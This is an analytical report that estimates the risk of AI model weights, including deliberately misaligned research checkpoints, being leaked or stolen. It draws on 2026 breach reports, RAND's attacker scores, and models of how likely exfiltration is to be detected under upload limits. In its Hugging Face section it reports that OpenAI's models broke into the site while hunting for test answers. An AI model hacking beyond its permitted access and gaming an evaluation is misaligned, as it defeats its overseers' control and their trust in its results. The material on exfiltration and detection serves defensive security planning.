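In May 2026 a gang called TeamPCP stole credentials from software developers by hiding malicious code in tools that developers routinely install. Security researchers call the campaign Mini Shai-Hulud. Notebookcheck's *VS Code supply chain attack hits GitHub, OpenAI, and Mistral AI* reports that on 11 May the gang compromised TanStack, a popular collection of free code for building web pages, and that its malware spread across about 170 packages. The malware reached the computer of a developer who worked on Nx Console, an add-on for a widely used code editor. On 18 May the gang used that access to publish a malicious version of the add-on, which one GitHub employee installed during the 18 minutes it was online.

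GitHub confirmed that the intruders then copied about 3,800 of its internal repositories. Some of these contain excerpts from customer support conversations, but GitHub said it had no evidence of harm to customer information stored outside them. By this account, the AI labs and other customers that keep code on the site did not lose theirs.

OpenAI confirmed that the campaign had compromised two employees' devices and that the intruders had taken a limited amount of credential material from some of its internal code repositories. It also decided to revoke the certificate used to verify that its Mac applications are genuine. Intruders can use stolen credentials to commit a larger theft later, as Microsoft found in 2024, so early statements about what they took aren't always complete.

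The gang and the company give very different accounts of what happened at Mistral.

| | TeamPCP's claim | Mistral's account |
|---|---|---|
| What was affected | About 450 internal repositories, 5 GB in all | One developer's device, some published software packages and a system for managing code |
| What the files contained | Code for training, fine-tuning, testing and running models | Nothing from its core code repositories |
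| Evidence offered | A list of file names, without samples | The result of an investigation it closed on 14 May |

TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that the gang asked for $25,000 and threatened to publish all the files if nobody bought them within a week. The listing includes repository names such as "mistral-finetune-internal" and "chatbot-security-evaluation". Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* notes that the names look plausible but that the seller supplied no proof. A list of repository names is much easier to get than the repositories themselves. The low price could equally suggest that the seller thought little of the files or wanted a quick sale.

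In its security advisory, Mistral (2026) found that the attack involved one developer's device and did not affect its infrastructure. The advisory mainly covers the contaminated packages, which were each online for about three hours, and doesn't mention the 450 repositories. However, Mistral acknowledged in a press statement that a code-management system had been compromised. Some of its code therefore probably leaked, though how much is still disputed.

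Mistral did not explicitly rule out a theft of weights, but it said that the attack had not compromised its research and testing environments, where unreleased checkpoints would probably be. The size of the archive is better evidence against one, because it comes from the seller, who had reason to exaggerate. The 5 GB archive averages about 11 MB for each of its 450 repositories, which is normal for code. A model with 70 billion weights would not fit into the whole archive even at four bits per weight, but an adapter like those in AuditBench easily could. A research team that saves a misaligned adapter in the same repository as its training code could lose it in this kind of theft, and neither the thief nor the team might notice.

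### Exposure by mistake at Anthropic

Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant, at the end of March 2026. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, reports that 500,000 lines leaked because Anthropic mistakenly included files in a software release. An AI system wrote the entry's summary, so it is weak evidence alone, but a security specialist quoted in CPO Magazine gives a similar figure of about 512,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files. Another entry in the database, OECD's *Anthropic AI Model Source Code Leak and Restricted Release* (2026), adds that no client data was exposed.

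Claude Code is a program that sends requests to Anthropic's models and acts on the answers. Its source code doesn't contain the models. At 40 characters a line, its 512,000 lines come to about 20 MB, roughly one seven-thousandth the size of a model with 70 billion weights. Someone can add a 20 MB folder to a release without noticing, but a large checkpoint would make the release thousands of times bigger, and the upload would probably fail or alarm somebody.

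Less than a week earlier, Fortune (2026) had reported that Anthropic had left internal documents where anyone could read them, including material about an unreleased model and a private retreat for European chief executives. This mistake is closer to how a checkpoint might leak, because a storage folder can hold files of any size and one wrong setting can expose them.

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) describes a third incident at Anthropic that spring, in which members of a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos on the day the company announced it. Anthropic had restricted the model because of its hacking abilities. The forum members could query the model, but there is no report that they obtained its weights, so the incident doesn't belong in a list of leaks. Anthropic can end that kind of access, but it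 could not revoke a copy of the weights.

Distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers, is not a leak of weights either. US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of distilling American models on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation may reduce thefts, since a competitor that can learn enough from a model's answers has less reason to steal the model. It wouldn't protect a misaligned checkpoint that outsiders cannot query, although few competitors would want to imitate one.

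### The break-in at Hugging Face

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they could have exposed the private checkpoints of many organisations at once. The attack began with a dataset containing hidden code, which Hugging Face's servers ran when they processed it. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder then collected credentials for the company's cloud services and moved through several internal groups of machines over a weekend. The company's log of the attack contained more than 17,000 events.

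Datasets and credentials were exposed, but by 16 July Hugging Face had found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models. It was still checking whether the intruder had reached customer or partner data. This does not establish whether the intruder read any private model files, which can be leaked without being changed and whose owners have the most to lose.

The attackers' aim makes a theft of weights less likely. ITPro reports that OpenAI found its models were looking for the answers to a test of their hacking skills. Most private checkpoints on Hugging Face would have been useless for that. A research group that kept a misaligned model there privately would still need to ask the company whether anyone had opened its files.

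### Intervals for very small counts

Statisticians have simple methods for estimating a rate from no events or only a few. Suppose that a group of labs has accumulated n lab-years without a leak. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no leak is exp(−rn). Setting this to 5% gives

exp(−rn) = 0.05, so r = 3.0/n

This upper limit comes from the rule of three, which also gave the earlier figure of 3% a year for the loss of an entire code base. With 30 lab-years and no leaks, the limit is 10% a year. The rule gives no lower limit, since a rate of zero would also explain the absence of leaks.

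After at least one leak, the exact Poisson interval gives limits on both sides. For k leaks in n lab-years, the lower limit is the rate at which k or more leaks would have had only a 2.5% chance of occurring. At the upper limit, k or fewer leaks would have had a 2.5% chance. With one leak, the two equations are

1 − exp(−rn) = 0.025, so r = 0.025/n

exp(−rn) × (1 + rn) = 0.025, so r = 5.57/n

One leak in 30 lab-years therefore gives a best estimate of 0.033 a year and an interval from about 0.0008 to 0.19. The chance that a lab has at least one leak over five years could be from 0.4% to 61%. The upper limit is 220 times the lower one for any number of lab-years, because n appears in both equations in the same way. More lab-years without another leak would lower both limits, but only further leaks would reduce the ratio between them.

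Like the earlier formula, these limits assume that leaks are independent and occur at a constant rate. They also assume the count is correct, so the real uncertainty is wider.

### How many lab-years?

The number of lab-years depends mostly on what counts as a lab. A narrow definition covers developers that make leading language models and normally withhold their best weights. The table counts lab-years for four such developers, starting when each first announced or described a large language model of its own that it did not publish and running to the end of October 2026.

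| Developer | Starting point | Lab-years |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3, mid-2020 | 6.4 |
| Google | LaMDA, May 2021 | 5.4 |
| Anthropic | Its first research models, December 2021 | 4.9 |
| xAI | Grok, November 2023 | 3.0 |
| Total | | About 20 |

None of the four leading labs has had a confirmed leak of its weights. By the rule of three, their yearly leak rate could still be as high as 15%. Source-code losses at the ten large technology companies occurred at a rate of about 5% per company per year. At that rate, the chance of seeing no leaks in the labs' 20 lab-years would be 36%. Their record is therefore not evidence that they protect weights better than those companies protected code.

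The narrow definition is also suspect because it leaves out Meta and Mistral, the two leading developers whose models leaked. Excluding them is reasonable in one respect, since both regularly published models and lightly guarded the two that leaked. But anyone who draws up the list after the leaks can find a reason to leave out the labs that had them, which would bias the rate downward, just as starting from Lapsus$ victims would bias it upward. Adding Meta from May 2022, when it began sharing an earlier model with researchers on request, and Mistral from September 2023 brings the total to about 27 lab-years and two leaks, or 7.4% a year.

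A wide definition includes every organisation that holds an unpublished model of some value. NovelAI's loss counts only under this definition. Nobody knows how many such organisations exist. Fireworks alone has more than 10,000 customers, although many of them use only public models. The last two rows below assume 250 and 2,500 organisations, each holding such a model for four years.

| Definition of a lab | Lab-years | Leaks | Yearly rate | 95% interval | Five-year chance |
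|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four developers that withhold their best models | 20 | 0 | Unknown | Below 15% | Below 53% |
| The same four, Meta and Mistral | 27 | 2 | 7.4% | 0.9% to 27% | 31% |
| 250 organisations (assumed) | 1,000 | 3 | 0.3% | 0.06% to 0.9% | 1.5% |
| 2,500 organisations (assumed) | 10,000 | 3 | 0.03% | 0.006% to 0.09% | 0.15% |

The yearly rate falls by a factor of about 250 between the second row and the last, although the number of leaks barely changes. The intervals for these two rows don't overlap. Each interval is calculated under a single definition, and the choice of definition affects the rate more than chance does.

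The wide definitions probably make the rate look too low. Newspapers report it when Meta loses a model, but if a firm with thirty employees lost a model that it had trained to sort insurance claims, hardly anyone would recognise the files, and the firm might never find out. Widening the definition therefore adds all of the smaller firms' lab-years but only some of their leaks. The Fireworks breach alone could add many missing leaks. If the intruder copied working checkpoints from 20 customers, the third row would have 23 leaks instead of three and a rate of 2.3% a year. The Poisson interval would no longer apply, because all 20 would have come from one break-in.

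The narrow list is too short, because Amazon, Microsoft, ByteDance and others also hold unpublished models. Adding ten such companies with four years each would bring the first row to 60 lab-years. If none of them has had a leak, the upper limit would fall from 15% to 5%.

A lab that keeps a deliberately misaligned checkpoint to itself should probably exclude leaks by authorised recipients from the count. If LLaMA did leave through a recipient, the six developers in the second row have had no known theft from their own servers in 27 lab-years, which puts an upper limit of 11% a year on the theft rate. With 250 organisations, NovelAI is the only case in 1,000 lab-years, a rate of 0.1% a year with an interval from 0.003% to 0.6%. A lab that shares its checkpoint with outside groups should include the other two leaks.

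More years without a leak will improve these figures only slowly. Lowering the upper limit to 1% a year would take 300 lab-years with no leak. The four developers in the narrow list add four lab-years every year, so they would reach 300 in about 2096.

### Why silence says little about secret theft

Every rate in the table leaves out thefts that stayed secret. The rule of three can allow for this. If only a share d of thefts ever becomes public, the upper limit on the true rate is

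r = 3/(n × d)

If there are 20 lab-years of data and one theft in ten becomes public, the absence of a public case only sets an upper limit of 1.5 thefts per lab per year, which rules out almost nothing.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that a foreign intelligence service has secretly copied weights from at least one of the four developers, and a 10% chance that such a theft, if it happened, would have become public by now. Since there is no public case, the forecaster should lower the first probability only from 50% to 47% (0.45 ÷ 0.95). For a theft that ends with the files on a public forum, the chance of discovery might be 95%, and the lack of a public case would lower the probability from 50% to about 5%.

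The assumption that only a few thefts come to light is hard to test but plausible. In early 2023 someone broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from employees' discussions. The intruder reportedly did not reach the systems that hold the models. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023, but the public did not learn of the break-in until the New York Times reported it in July 2024.

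Victims can also fail to notice a breach. David points out that Uber's alerts did not go off when the intruder at Fireworks used the company's valid credentials to read drivers' licence data that Uber had stored for it. Uber found out from Fireworks. Fireworks first reported no evidence of access to customers' models, then reported about a month later that the intruder had reached some of their weights. Both companies had a strong reason to investigate because they already knew that something had gone wrong. A developer may have no such warning if an intruder copies its weights with an employee's valid login.

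## Expert judgement on the theft of model weights

Experts can estimate the danger from thefts that nobody has counted, including secret ones. Some have defended AI companies or worked in national security, so they may know of attacks that never became public. They usually estimate how likely an attack is to succeed once someone attempts it. Turning that into a yearly chance of a leak also requires an estimate of how often people try.

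### RAND's scores for 38 routes

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organisation RAND, contains unusually detailed expert judgements. It lists 38 routes that could help an attacker steal a model's weights, ranging from deceiving employees to a military takeover of the building, and scores each route for five classes of attacker. Each score from 1 to 5 covers a 20-percentage-point band of the chance of success, so a 1 means up to 20% and a 5 means more than 80%.

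RAND defines the classes by the resources behind a single operation. The last column below shows the number of routes on which each class scores 4 or 5, which means the experts put its chance of success above about 60%.

| Class | Resources for one operation | Typical attackers | Routes scoring 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | 0 |
| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | 2 |
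| OC3 | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | Crime syndicates, disgruntled employees | 13 |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Leading state-backed groups | 18 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 29 |

Bribing or otherwise winning over an employee scores 1 for the two weakest classes of attacker, 4 for the next two and 5 for the strongest. Finding an extra, less secure copy of sensitive data scores 2, 2, 3, 5 and 5, from weakest to strongest. The second example matters for research checkpoints because a team that copies a model to another machine for an experiment may create a less secure copy without thinking of it as a security decision.

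RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts to get the scores. Fourteen worked at leading AI companies (eight of them in security), six were government specialists in information security, and the rest came from the security industry, independent AI work and the study of insider threats. RAND first asked for estimates, then showed experts the provisional scores and invited corrections, and finally held workshops where the experts could debate in person.

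Most of the 32 experts commented on only a minority of the routes, so each score does not represent the views of all 32. Some gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, and RAND describes the results as a "center of mass" of opinion, not a mathematical average. Seeing a provisional score may also have pulled the experts' answers towards it. They agreed more about weak attackers than about strong ones, and more about ordinary hacking than about bribery, physical break-ins or compromised suppliers. The scores are therefore least reliable for state espionage, where public counts are also least useful.

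### What the scores measure

A score of 4 for bribery by a crime syndicate means a 60% to 80% chance that the bribery directly helps the syndicate towards the weights, even if several obstacles to stealing them remain. RAND assumes that the victim is an average technology company with only widely available protections. Many AI developers would claim to have better ones.

The experts also had to assume an attacker who wants the weights. RAND's definition covers whether the weakness exists, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker would be willing to do so if that were necessary to steal the weights. It does not cover how many attackers want a particular model. That omission may be reasonable for a company's most capable model, but it is serious for a misaligned research checkpoint that hardly anyone has heard of.

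RAND describes the attacker behind each score in two slightly different ways. A note to the scores refers to an arbitrary member of the class, while the accompanying explanation refers to the member best at that kind of attack. The difference is largest for OC3, which includes both criminal gangs and employees. If the second description is right, the bribery score may reflect a gang and another score an employee, in which case no single attacker has all 13 high scores.

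Under these definitions, succeeding on one route may only get the attacker one step closer to the files. The routes are also not independent, because a company that is careless about passwords is probably careless about other things. Treating thirteen routes, each with a 60% chance, as independent ways to steal the weights would give the absurd result that an OC3 attacker has a 99.999% chance of success (1 − 0.4^13).

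### Five security levels

RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each class of attacker. A system at SL1 can probably stop amateurs, and one at SL2 can probably stop most opportunistic professionals. SL3 extends this to crime syndicates and insiders, and SL4 to most standard operations by leading state-backed groups. For SL5, RAND says only that one could "plausibly" claim the system stops most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against those states, and that developing the necessary measures might take about five years.

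Each level has a list of minimum protections. RAND assigned a protection to a level partly by checking which attackers scored above 1 on the route it blocks. RAND therefore treats a route as infeasible for a class of attackers that scores 1 on it, although a score of 1 allows up to a 20% chance of success.

The definitions attach no percentage or period to "likely", so the leak rate implied by a level depends heavily on how the word is read. If it meant an 80% chance of preventing theft for two years, the rate would be 0.112 thefts a year. If it meant an 80% chance of stopping each operation, and a lab faced ten operations in those two years, the chance of at least one theft would be 89%.

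### Where AI developers stand

In 2024, RAND listed eight urgent measures that leading AI companies had not yet comprehensively implemented. They included keeping all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems, which is part of SL2, and a programme against insider threats, which is part of SL3. At least some leading developers therefore probably fell short of SL2 at the time. RAND thought most of the eight were feasible within about a year.

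RAND's later study of algorithmic insights is more positive but very tentative. RAND says the lower levels resemble good industry practice that most leading developers "might already be implementing". This does not establish that any particular company has reached a given level.

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had adopted a stricter security standard, ASL-3, intended to stop most non-state attackers. Its policy at the time did not require protection against sophisticated insiders, so ASL-3 was narrower than RAND's SL3, despite the similar name. Anthropic was also reporting on its own security. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumed weaker security in its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, in which the fictional leading AI company is still at SL2 in early 2026.

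These statements support a rough estimate of SL2 or SL3 for leading developers in 2025 and 2026, but they are not enough to assign a level to any one developer. They are even weaker evidence about universities and small research groups. RAND's levels describe systems rather than whole companies, so a company may protect its flagship model at one level and a research checkpoint at a lower one.

### From a chance of success to a yearly rate

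If attackers make m attempts a year on a lab, and each has a chance p of ending in a complete theft, the expected number of thefts a year is

r = m × p

Suppose p is 10% (an invented figure) and the attempts are independent. The same judgement about p then leads to very different yearly chances.

| Attempts on one lab | Yearly chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|
| One every ten years | 1% |
| One a year | 10% |
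| Ten a year | 65% |

The last figure is too high if the 10% is an average over labs whose security differs. Suppose these attackers always fail against half the labs and steal the weights in 20% of attempts against the other half. The average is still 10%, but ten attempts on a randomly chosen lab have only a 45% chance of at least one success, because all ten fail if the lab is in the first half.

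RAND says that the most capable countries can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and it cites press reports that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. These totals cover targets worldwide, including armies, ministries and telephone networks. If one in a hundred of a country's OC4 operations targeted a given lab's weights, the lab would face about one attempt a year from that country, but if only one in ten thousand did, it would face about one a century. Which fraction is right affects the answer much more than whether p is 10% or 20%, and interviews about how attacks work provide little evidence about the fraction.

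### When every step has to succeed

RAND's scores cover individual routes, so estimating p requires combining the steps of an attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cyber attacks that do this. In its fully worked example, a ransomware gang of about ten people breaks into a firm with 75 to 250 employees, copies its data, encrypts its files and demands about $100,000. The gang picks victims whose software has a known flaw, whatever data they hold. Another of the nine scenarios, espionage by a top-level state attacker, is closer to the theft of weights by a government.

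The ransomware attack in the example has 11 steps, and it fails if any one of them fails. Murray and colleagues treat the first two, finding a target and preparing the tools, as almost certain to succeed. Someone stealing weights could skip the last, encrypting the victim's files. That leaves eight uncertain steps, from entering the network to sending the data out.

If each of these eight steps had a 75% chance of success, given success in the steps before it, the chance of completing all of them would be

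0.75^8 ≈ 10%

The 75% figure is invented, but it is useful because Murray and colleagues put the chance of technical success for the whole ransomware attack at about 10%. An attacker who is likely to succeed at each step can still usually fail overall. An insider who is allowed to open the checkpoint may need only the last two steps, collecting the files and sending them out. At 75% for each step, the insider's chance of success is 56%. The long chain describes an outsider's attack, so the product of its steps is little guide to an employee's chance of success.

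Suppose an expert gives a range of 60% to 90% for each step and is 90% sure that the true value lies inside it.

| Chance at every step (invented) | Chance of completing all eight |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1.7% |
| 75% | 10% |
| 90% | 43% |

A range of 1.7% to 43% is much too wide if the errors in the eight steps are independent. The expert thinks each step has a 5% chance of being below 60%, so the chance that all eight are below it is 0.05^8, or about one in 26 billion. Usually some steps will be harder than expected and others easier, so the errors will partly cancel. A better method is to draw a random value for each step, multiply the values, and repeat this many times. With a bell-shaped distribution for each step, 90% of the products fall between roughly 5% and 17%.

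The cancellation depends on the errors being independent. If the expert has underestimated how well companies monitor their networks, that one mistake will make most of the eight figures too high, and the true range will be closer to the wide one. A realistic range for an outsider's chance of success therefore lies between the narrow range and the wide one, and running more simulations cannot show where.

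### Counting the attackers

Murray and colleagues use random draws to combine the main parts of their models, but their estimate of the number of gangs has the same problem. They start from about 700 affiliates, which are individuals or gangs that carry out attacks with rented ransomware, and multiply by the share that fits each part of the scenario.

| | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
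| Affiliates that are gangs of about ten | 10% | 29% | 50% |
| Share of those that attack firms of this size | 25% | 40% | 50% |
| Share of those that both steal and encrypt data | 20% | 40% | 70% |
| Share of those that enter through a software flaw | 32% | 29% | 32% |
| Gangs remaining out of 700 | 1 | 9 | 39 |

They round the results to 1, 10 and 40, and use 1 and 40 as the 5th and 95th percentiles. The low figure assumes that the first three shares are all low at once, and the high figure that they are all high. If the low and high values for each share were themselves 5th and 95th percentiles, and the errors were independent, the 90% range would be narrower, at about 2 to 19 gangs. But the calculation keeps the 700 fixed, which is itself a guess based partly on the size of one well-known ransomware operation. Allowing for uncertainty in that number would widen the range again.

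The estimate of attempts has a different weakness. Murray and colleagues had data on successes, so whether these came from many attempts or a high chance of success was largely an assumption. They settle on 200 attempts a year for each gang, with a range of 75 to 500, after comparing three calculations. One starts with about 3.5 successful attacks a year per gang member. They divide this by an assumed 10% chance of success to get 35 attempts per person, or 350 for a gang of ten. With a 5% chance, the same evidence would have given 700 for the gang.

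Ten ransomware gangs making 200 attempts each produce 2,000 attempts a year, about 200 of which succeed technically. If those attempts are spread over a million firms (an invented figure), each firm has a 0.02% chance of an attack succeeding in a given year. If they are spread over 20 AI labs instead, each lab faces 100 attempts a year. Neither the number of gangs nor the number of attempts can be used to estimate checkpoint theft, because ransomware gangs have far more potential victims than a thief who wants a particular kind of model.

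Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They also asked nine cyber-security experts how AI would change the figures in one of the scenarios. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attempts, than about probabilities. This disagreement makes leaks harder to estimate, because RAND's scores leave out the number of attempts.

### Forecasts with dates

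A dated forecast of weight theft avoids this difficulty because the forecaster has to consider both attempts and success. *AI 2027* titles its section for February 2027 "China Steals Agent-2", and in it Chinese spies take the weights of a fictional company's most advanced model. The date has not arrived, so the prediction is unresolved. It is also difficult to score because it is an event in a story, and a writer could reasonably include a theft that seemed 30% likely if the alternatives seemed even less likely.

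In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that AI labs would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months. He was writing about research secrets, not specifically weights. The 24 months ended in June 2026 without a clear result, because the public might not be able to detect a successful secret transfer.

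Forecasting platforms face this problem whenever they ask about espionage, because someone has to decide how the question resolved. They may never be able to reliably resolve "Will a state steal a leading lab's weights by the end of 2027?" They can resolve "Will a major newspaper report that a state has done so?", but the answer also depends on whether a theft becomes public. If a theft has a 50% chance of happening and, if it happens, a 10% chance of being reported in time, the right answer to the newspaper question is about 5%, ignoring false reports. A reader who took that 5% for the chance of a theft would underestimate it by a factor of ten.

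### How far to trust the experts

The best argument for using these judgements is that RAND's experts were considering the theft of a closely held model. Breach databases mostly record thefts of other things, and the few known leaks of weights mostly involve models that their developers had already shared. Many of the national-security specialists also told RAND that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. People with that knowledge can correct for cases that are missing from news reports.

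Nobody can tell whether the attacks that RAND's experts scored at 60% to 80% succeed that often, because the experts gave only one set of scores and companies and governments rarely disclose such attacks. By contrast, anyone can check the record of a weather forecaster who has said "70%" hundreds of times.

The available judgements also overlap in their authors and frameworks. Murray and colleagues took their classes of attacker from RAND, and Murray's co-authors include people from RAND and from Irregular, a security company. Irregular's chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary on the company's website. *AI 2027* also uses RAND's security levels. Agreement among these works is some evidence, but much weaker than agreement among groups that had started from different assumptions.

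Security specialists may gain from a pessimistic answer, since worried companies hire them and buy their products. But not everyone RAND interviewed had this incentive. A security chief at an AI company might exaggerate the danger to get a larger budget, or play it down to avoid suggesting that the company is easy to steal from. Because the direction of the bias is uncertain, it would be a mistake to apply a standard discount to the answers.

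The age of the estimates is a more definite problem. RAND published its scores in 2024 and warned that some could change rapidly. The ransomware figures are for attackers who get no meaningful help from AI, but Murray and colleagues estimated that the AI systems available at the time already raised the risk in seven of their nine scenarios. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so attackers with small budgets may now be capable of things that RAND's experts expected only from larger teams.

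The lack of known thefts from leading developers is only a weak check on expert estimates, but it does count against very high ones. Suppose each of the four developers that withhold their best models faces one serious attempt a year, with a 10% chance of success, and one theft in ten becomes public. The chance of no publicly known theft in their 20 lab-years would then be 82%. With ten attempts a year, it would fall to 14%, so the lack of known thefts would count against that estimate even though it assumes most thefts stay secret.

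Comparisons between attackers are safer to use than the percentages, because the order would not change if RAND's experts had overestimated every attacker's chances by a similar amount. The experts gave high scores to crime syndicates and insiders on 13 routes, and to opportunistic professionals on only two. Even a lab that distrusts every individual score can reasonably conclude that its risk depends heavily on which of these groups wants its checkpoint.

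## Adjusting for file size, attacker interest and access controls

Large technology companies had source-code leaks at a rate of about 5% a year, but a deliberately misaligned checkpoint differs from source code in its size, in who might want it and in how many people can copy it. An estimator can adjust for each difference by multiplying that rate by a rate ratio. If a difference makes a leak half as likely, its ratio is 0.5 and the 5% becomes 2.5%. Nobody has measured these ratios for misaligned checkpoints. An estimator can get some idea of the ratio for size by calculation, but estimates of the other two depend mostly on developers' accounts of their own security and on guesses about motives.

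### How large the files are

A weight normally takes up two bytes, so a model with one trillion weights takes up 2 TB and a model with seven billion takes up 14 GB.

An adapter is far smaller because it stores its changes in a condensed form. A typical table of weights in Llama 3.3 70B, the public model behind AuditBench, has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or about 67 million weights. The usual kind of adapter stores two narrow tables, one with 8,192 rows and r columns and the other with r rows and 8,192 columns, and multiplying them gives a change for every weight. With r = 16, the two tables hold 262,144 numbers, which is 256 times fewer than if each change were stored separately. An adapter of this kind for all the main tables in the model has about 207 million weights and takes up 0.4 GB.

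The table shows how long each file takes to send over a connection of one gigabit (125 MB) a second, and under a limit of 100 GB a day. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, by Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, uses that limit in an illustration.

| File | Size | At 1 gigabit a second | At 100 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with 1 trillion weights | 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 20 days |
| Model with 70 billion weights | 140 GB | 19 minutes | 1.4 days |
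| Model with 7 billion weights | 14 GB | Under 2 minutes | 3.4 hours |
| Adapter for the 70-billion model | 0.4 GB | 3 seconds | 6 minutes |

Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* says that source code and emails are usually much smaller than model weights. This holds for the first row, but the 140 GB model is smaller than the Samsung archive that Lapsus$ published, and an adapter is smaller than many code archives.

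### From transfer time to the chance of detection

A slow transfer gives the defender more time to notice. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, model an intruder who has already reached the weights and has to send them out over the network. They assume that the defender has the same chance p of detecting the intruder every day. The chance that a transfer lasting T days goes unnoticed is then

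(1 − p)^T

A 2 TB model takes five days to send at 400 GB a day and 60 days at 33 GB a day. If p, the daily chance of detection, is 10%, the five-day transfer goes unnoticed 59% of the time and the 60-day transfer 0.2% of the time. Making the daily limit 12 times stricter therefore makes an unnoticed transfer about 330 times less likely.

Under the 100 GB limit, the theft of the 2 TB model goes unnoticed 12% of the time. If a thief can almost always finish copying source code before anyone notices, the rate ratio for size is about 0.12 for this model, about 0.86 for the model with 70 billion weights and almost exactly 1 for the adapter. With no limit, the 2 TB model takes 4.4 hours to send and its theft goes unnoticed 98% of the time, so its ratio is also close to 1. On these assumptions, size protects a checkpoint only if the lab restricts outgoing traffic.

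The 10% daily chance of detection is an assumption, and some evidence suggests it is too high. Russian hackers were inside Microsoft's email accounts for at least a month before the company detected them. At 10% a day, intruders would go undetected for a month only about 4% of the time. But reading emails is less conspicuous than moving terabytes of data.

Differences between labs in how likely they are to notice a transfer matter more than the exact average. Suppose half of labs would never notice it and the other half have a 20% chance of noticing it each day. The average daily chance is still 10%, but a 60-day transfer from a randomly chosen lab goes unnoticed about 50% of the time, compared with 0.2% if every lab had a 10% chance. Compression research has also weakened the protection that size gives, so a ratio based on the full file size will tend to be too low.

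The ratio doesn't apply to every route. Brown and colleagues exclude insiders who can physically reach the machines, because they could carry the files out on a portable drive. A limit on the lab's network also has no effect on an outside research group that already has a copy. A large file size can also increase the risk, because a team that can't fit a checkpoint on its own machines may have to store it with another company.

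### Limits in developers' own documents

Anthropic says it uses the size of its models as a defence. In *Activating ASL3 Protections*, from May 2025, it announced "preliminary" limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. It expected the limits to become strict enough over time that even an intruder who had thoroughly compromised its other defences would find it very difficult to remove a model undetected. In the accompanying technical report, Anthropic adds that introducing the limits forced it to understand what data was leaving its systems, and that it may eventually need to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

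Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists the limits on outbound data first among ten notable security controls. It makes a more modest claim than the earlier description, saying that the limits make removing "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. Neither description gives a figure, so outsiders can't tell whether removing a 2 TB model would take five days or 60. But even if it took 60 days, a 0.4 GB adapter could be removed at the same rate in less than 20 minutes.

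OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes a different kind of restriction, in which research systems block outgoing connections by default and staff explicitly list the ones they allow. This limits where data can go regardless of file size, so it can protect an adapter as well as a large model. It is less useful if an intruder sends the files through an allowed connection. *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* says that OpenAI also wants AI systems to be able to work while cut off from the internet and other untrusted networks.

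After its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI said it was raising security standards for the environments where it trains and tests models, at "great cost and delays" to its research. The changes are meant to restrict what the models can reach, but some should also make it harder for a thief to take files out of research systems, where a misaligned checkpoint would probably be.

Rinberg and colleagues point out that a developer can't limit outgoing data to less than the amount it has to send to customers. Redwood Research argues that limits therefore suit a developer's most powerful model best, because weaker models often produce much more text relative to their size. A misaligned research checkpoint should be an exception, since it has no customers. A lab could let almost no data leave the machines that hold it, as long as its researchers were willing to work on those machines.

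### Who would want a misaligned model

Most people who would steal a model probably want a capable one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, the RAND study of research secrets, notes that someone with the weights of a leading model can use it immediately, without doing their own research (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). Such a thief would still want a deliberately misaligned version of a secret leading model, because they might be able to train the bad behaviour out of it, but not a misaligned version of a public model, because they could download the original.

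For most criminal purposes, a model with a hidden preference for one country's interests would be no improvement on a stolen ordinary model. A misaligned model might help with requests that an ordinary model refuses, but some of an ordinary model's safeguards are separate programs that a thief would leave behind. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), and Fable 5 has broader filters to block dangerous requests. Someone who stole the weights would get neither set of filters.

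There are also easier ways than theft to use a model without its filters. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for about 11 months, until April 2026, Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run on the platforms where people rate its models' answers. Roughly 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, had access. They could use the models but not obtain the weights, but that would have been enough for someone who only wanted answers.

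Thieves who want money can use a model in a product, sell it or demand a ransom. A checkpoint with a hidden bad behaviour is a poor basis for a product, and a buyer could not be sure what else was wrong with it. No price for such a checkpoint is known, and the nearest comparison is the $25,000 that TeamPCP asked for what it claimed was Mistral's code. Thieves could still demand a ransom for a checkpoint with no market value.

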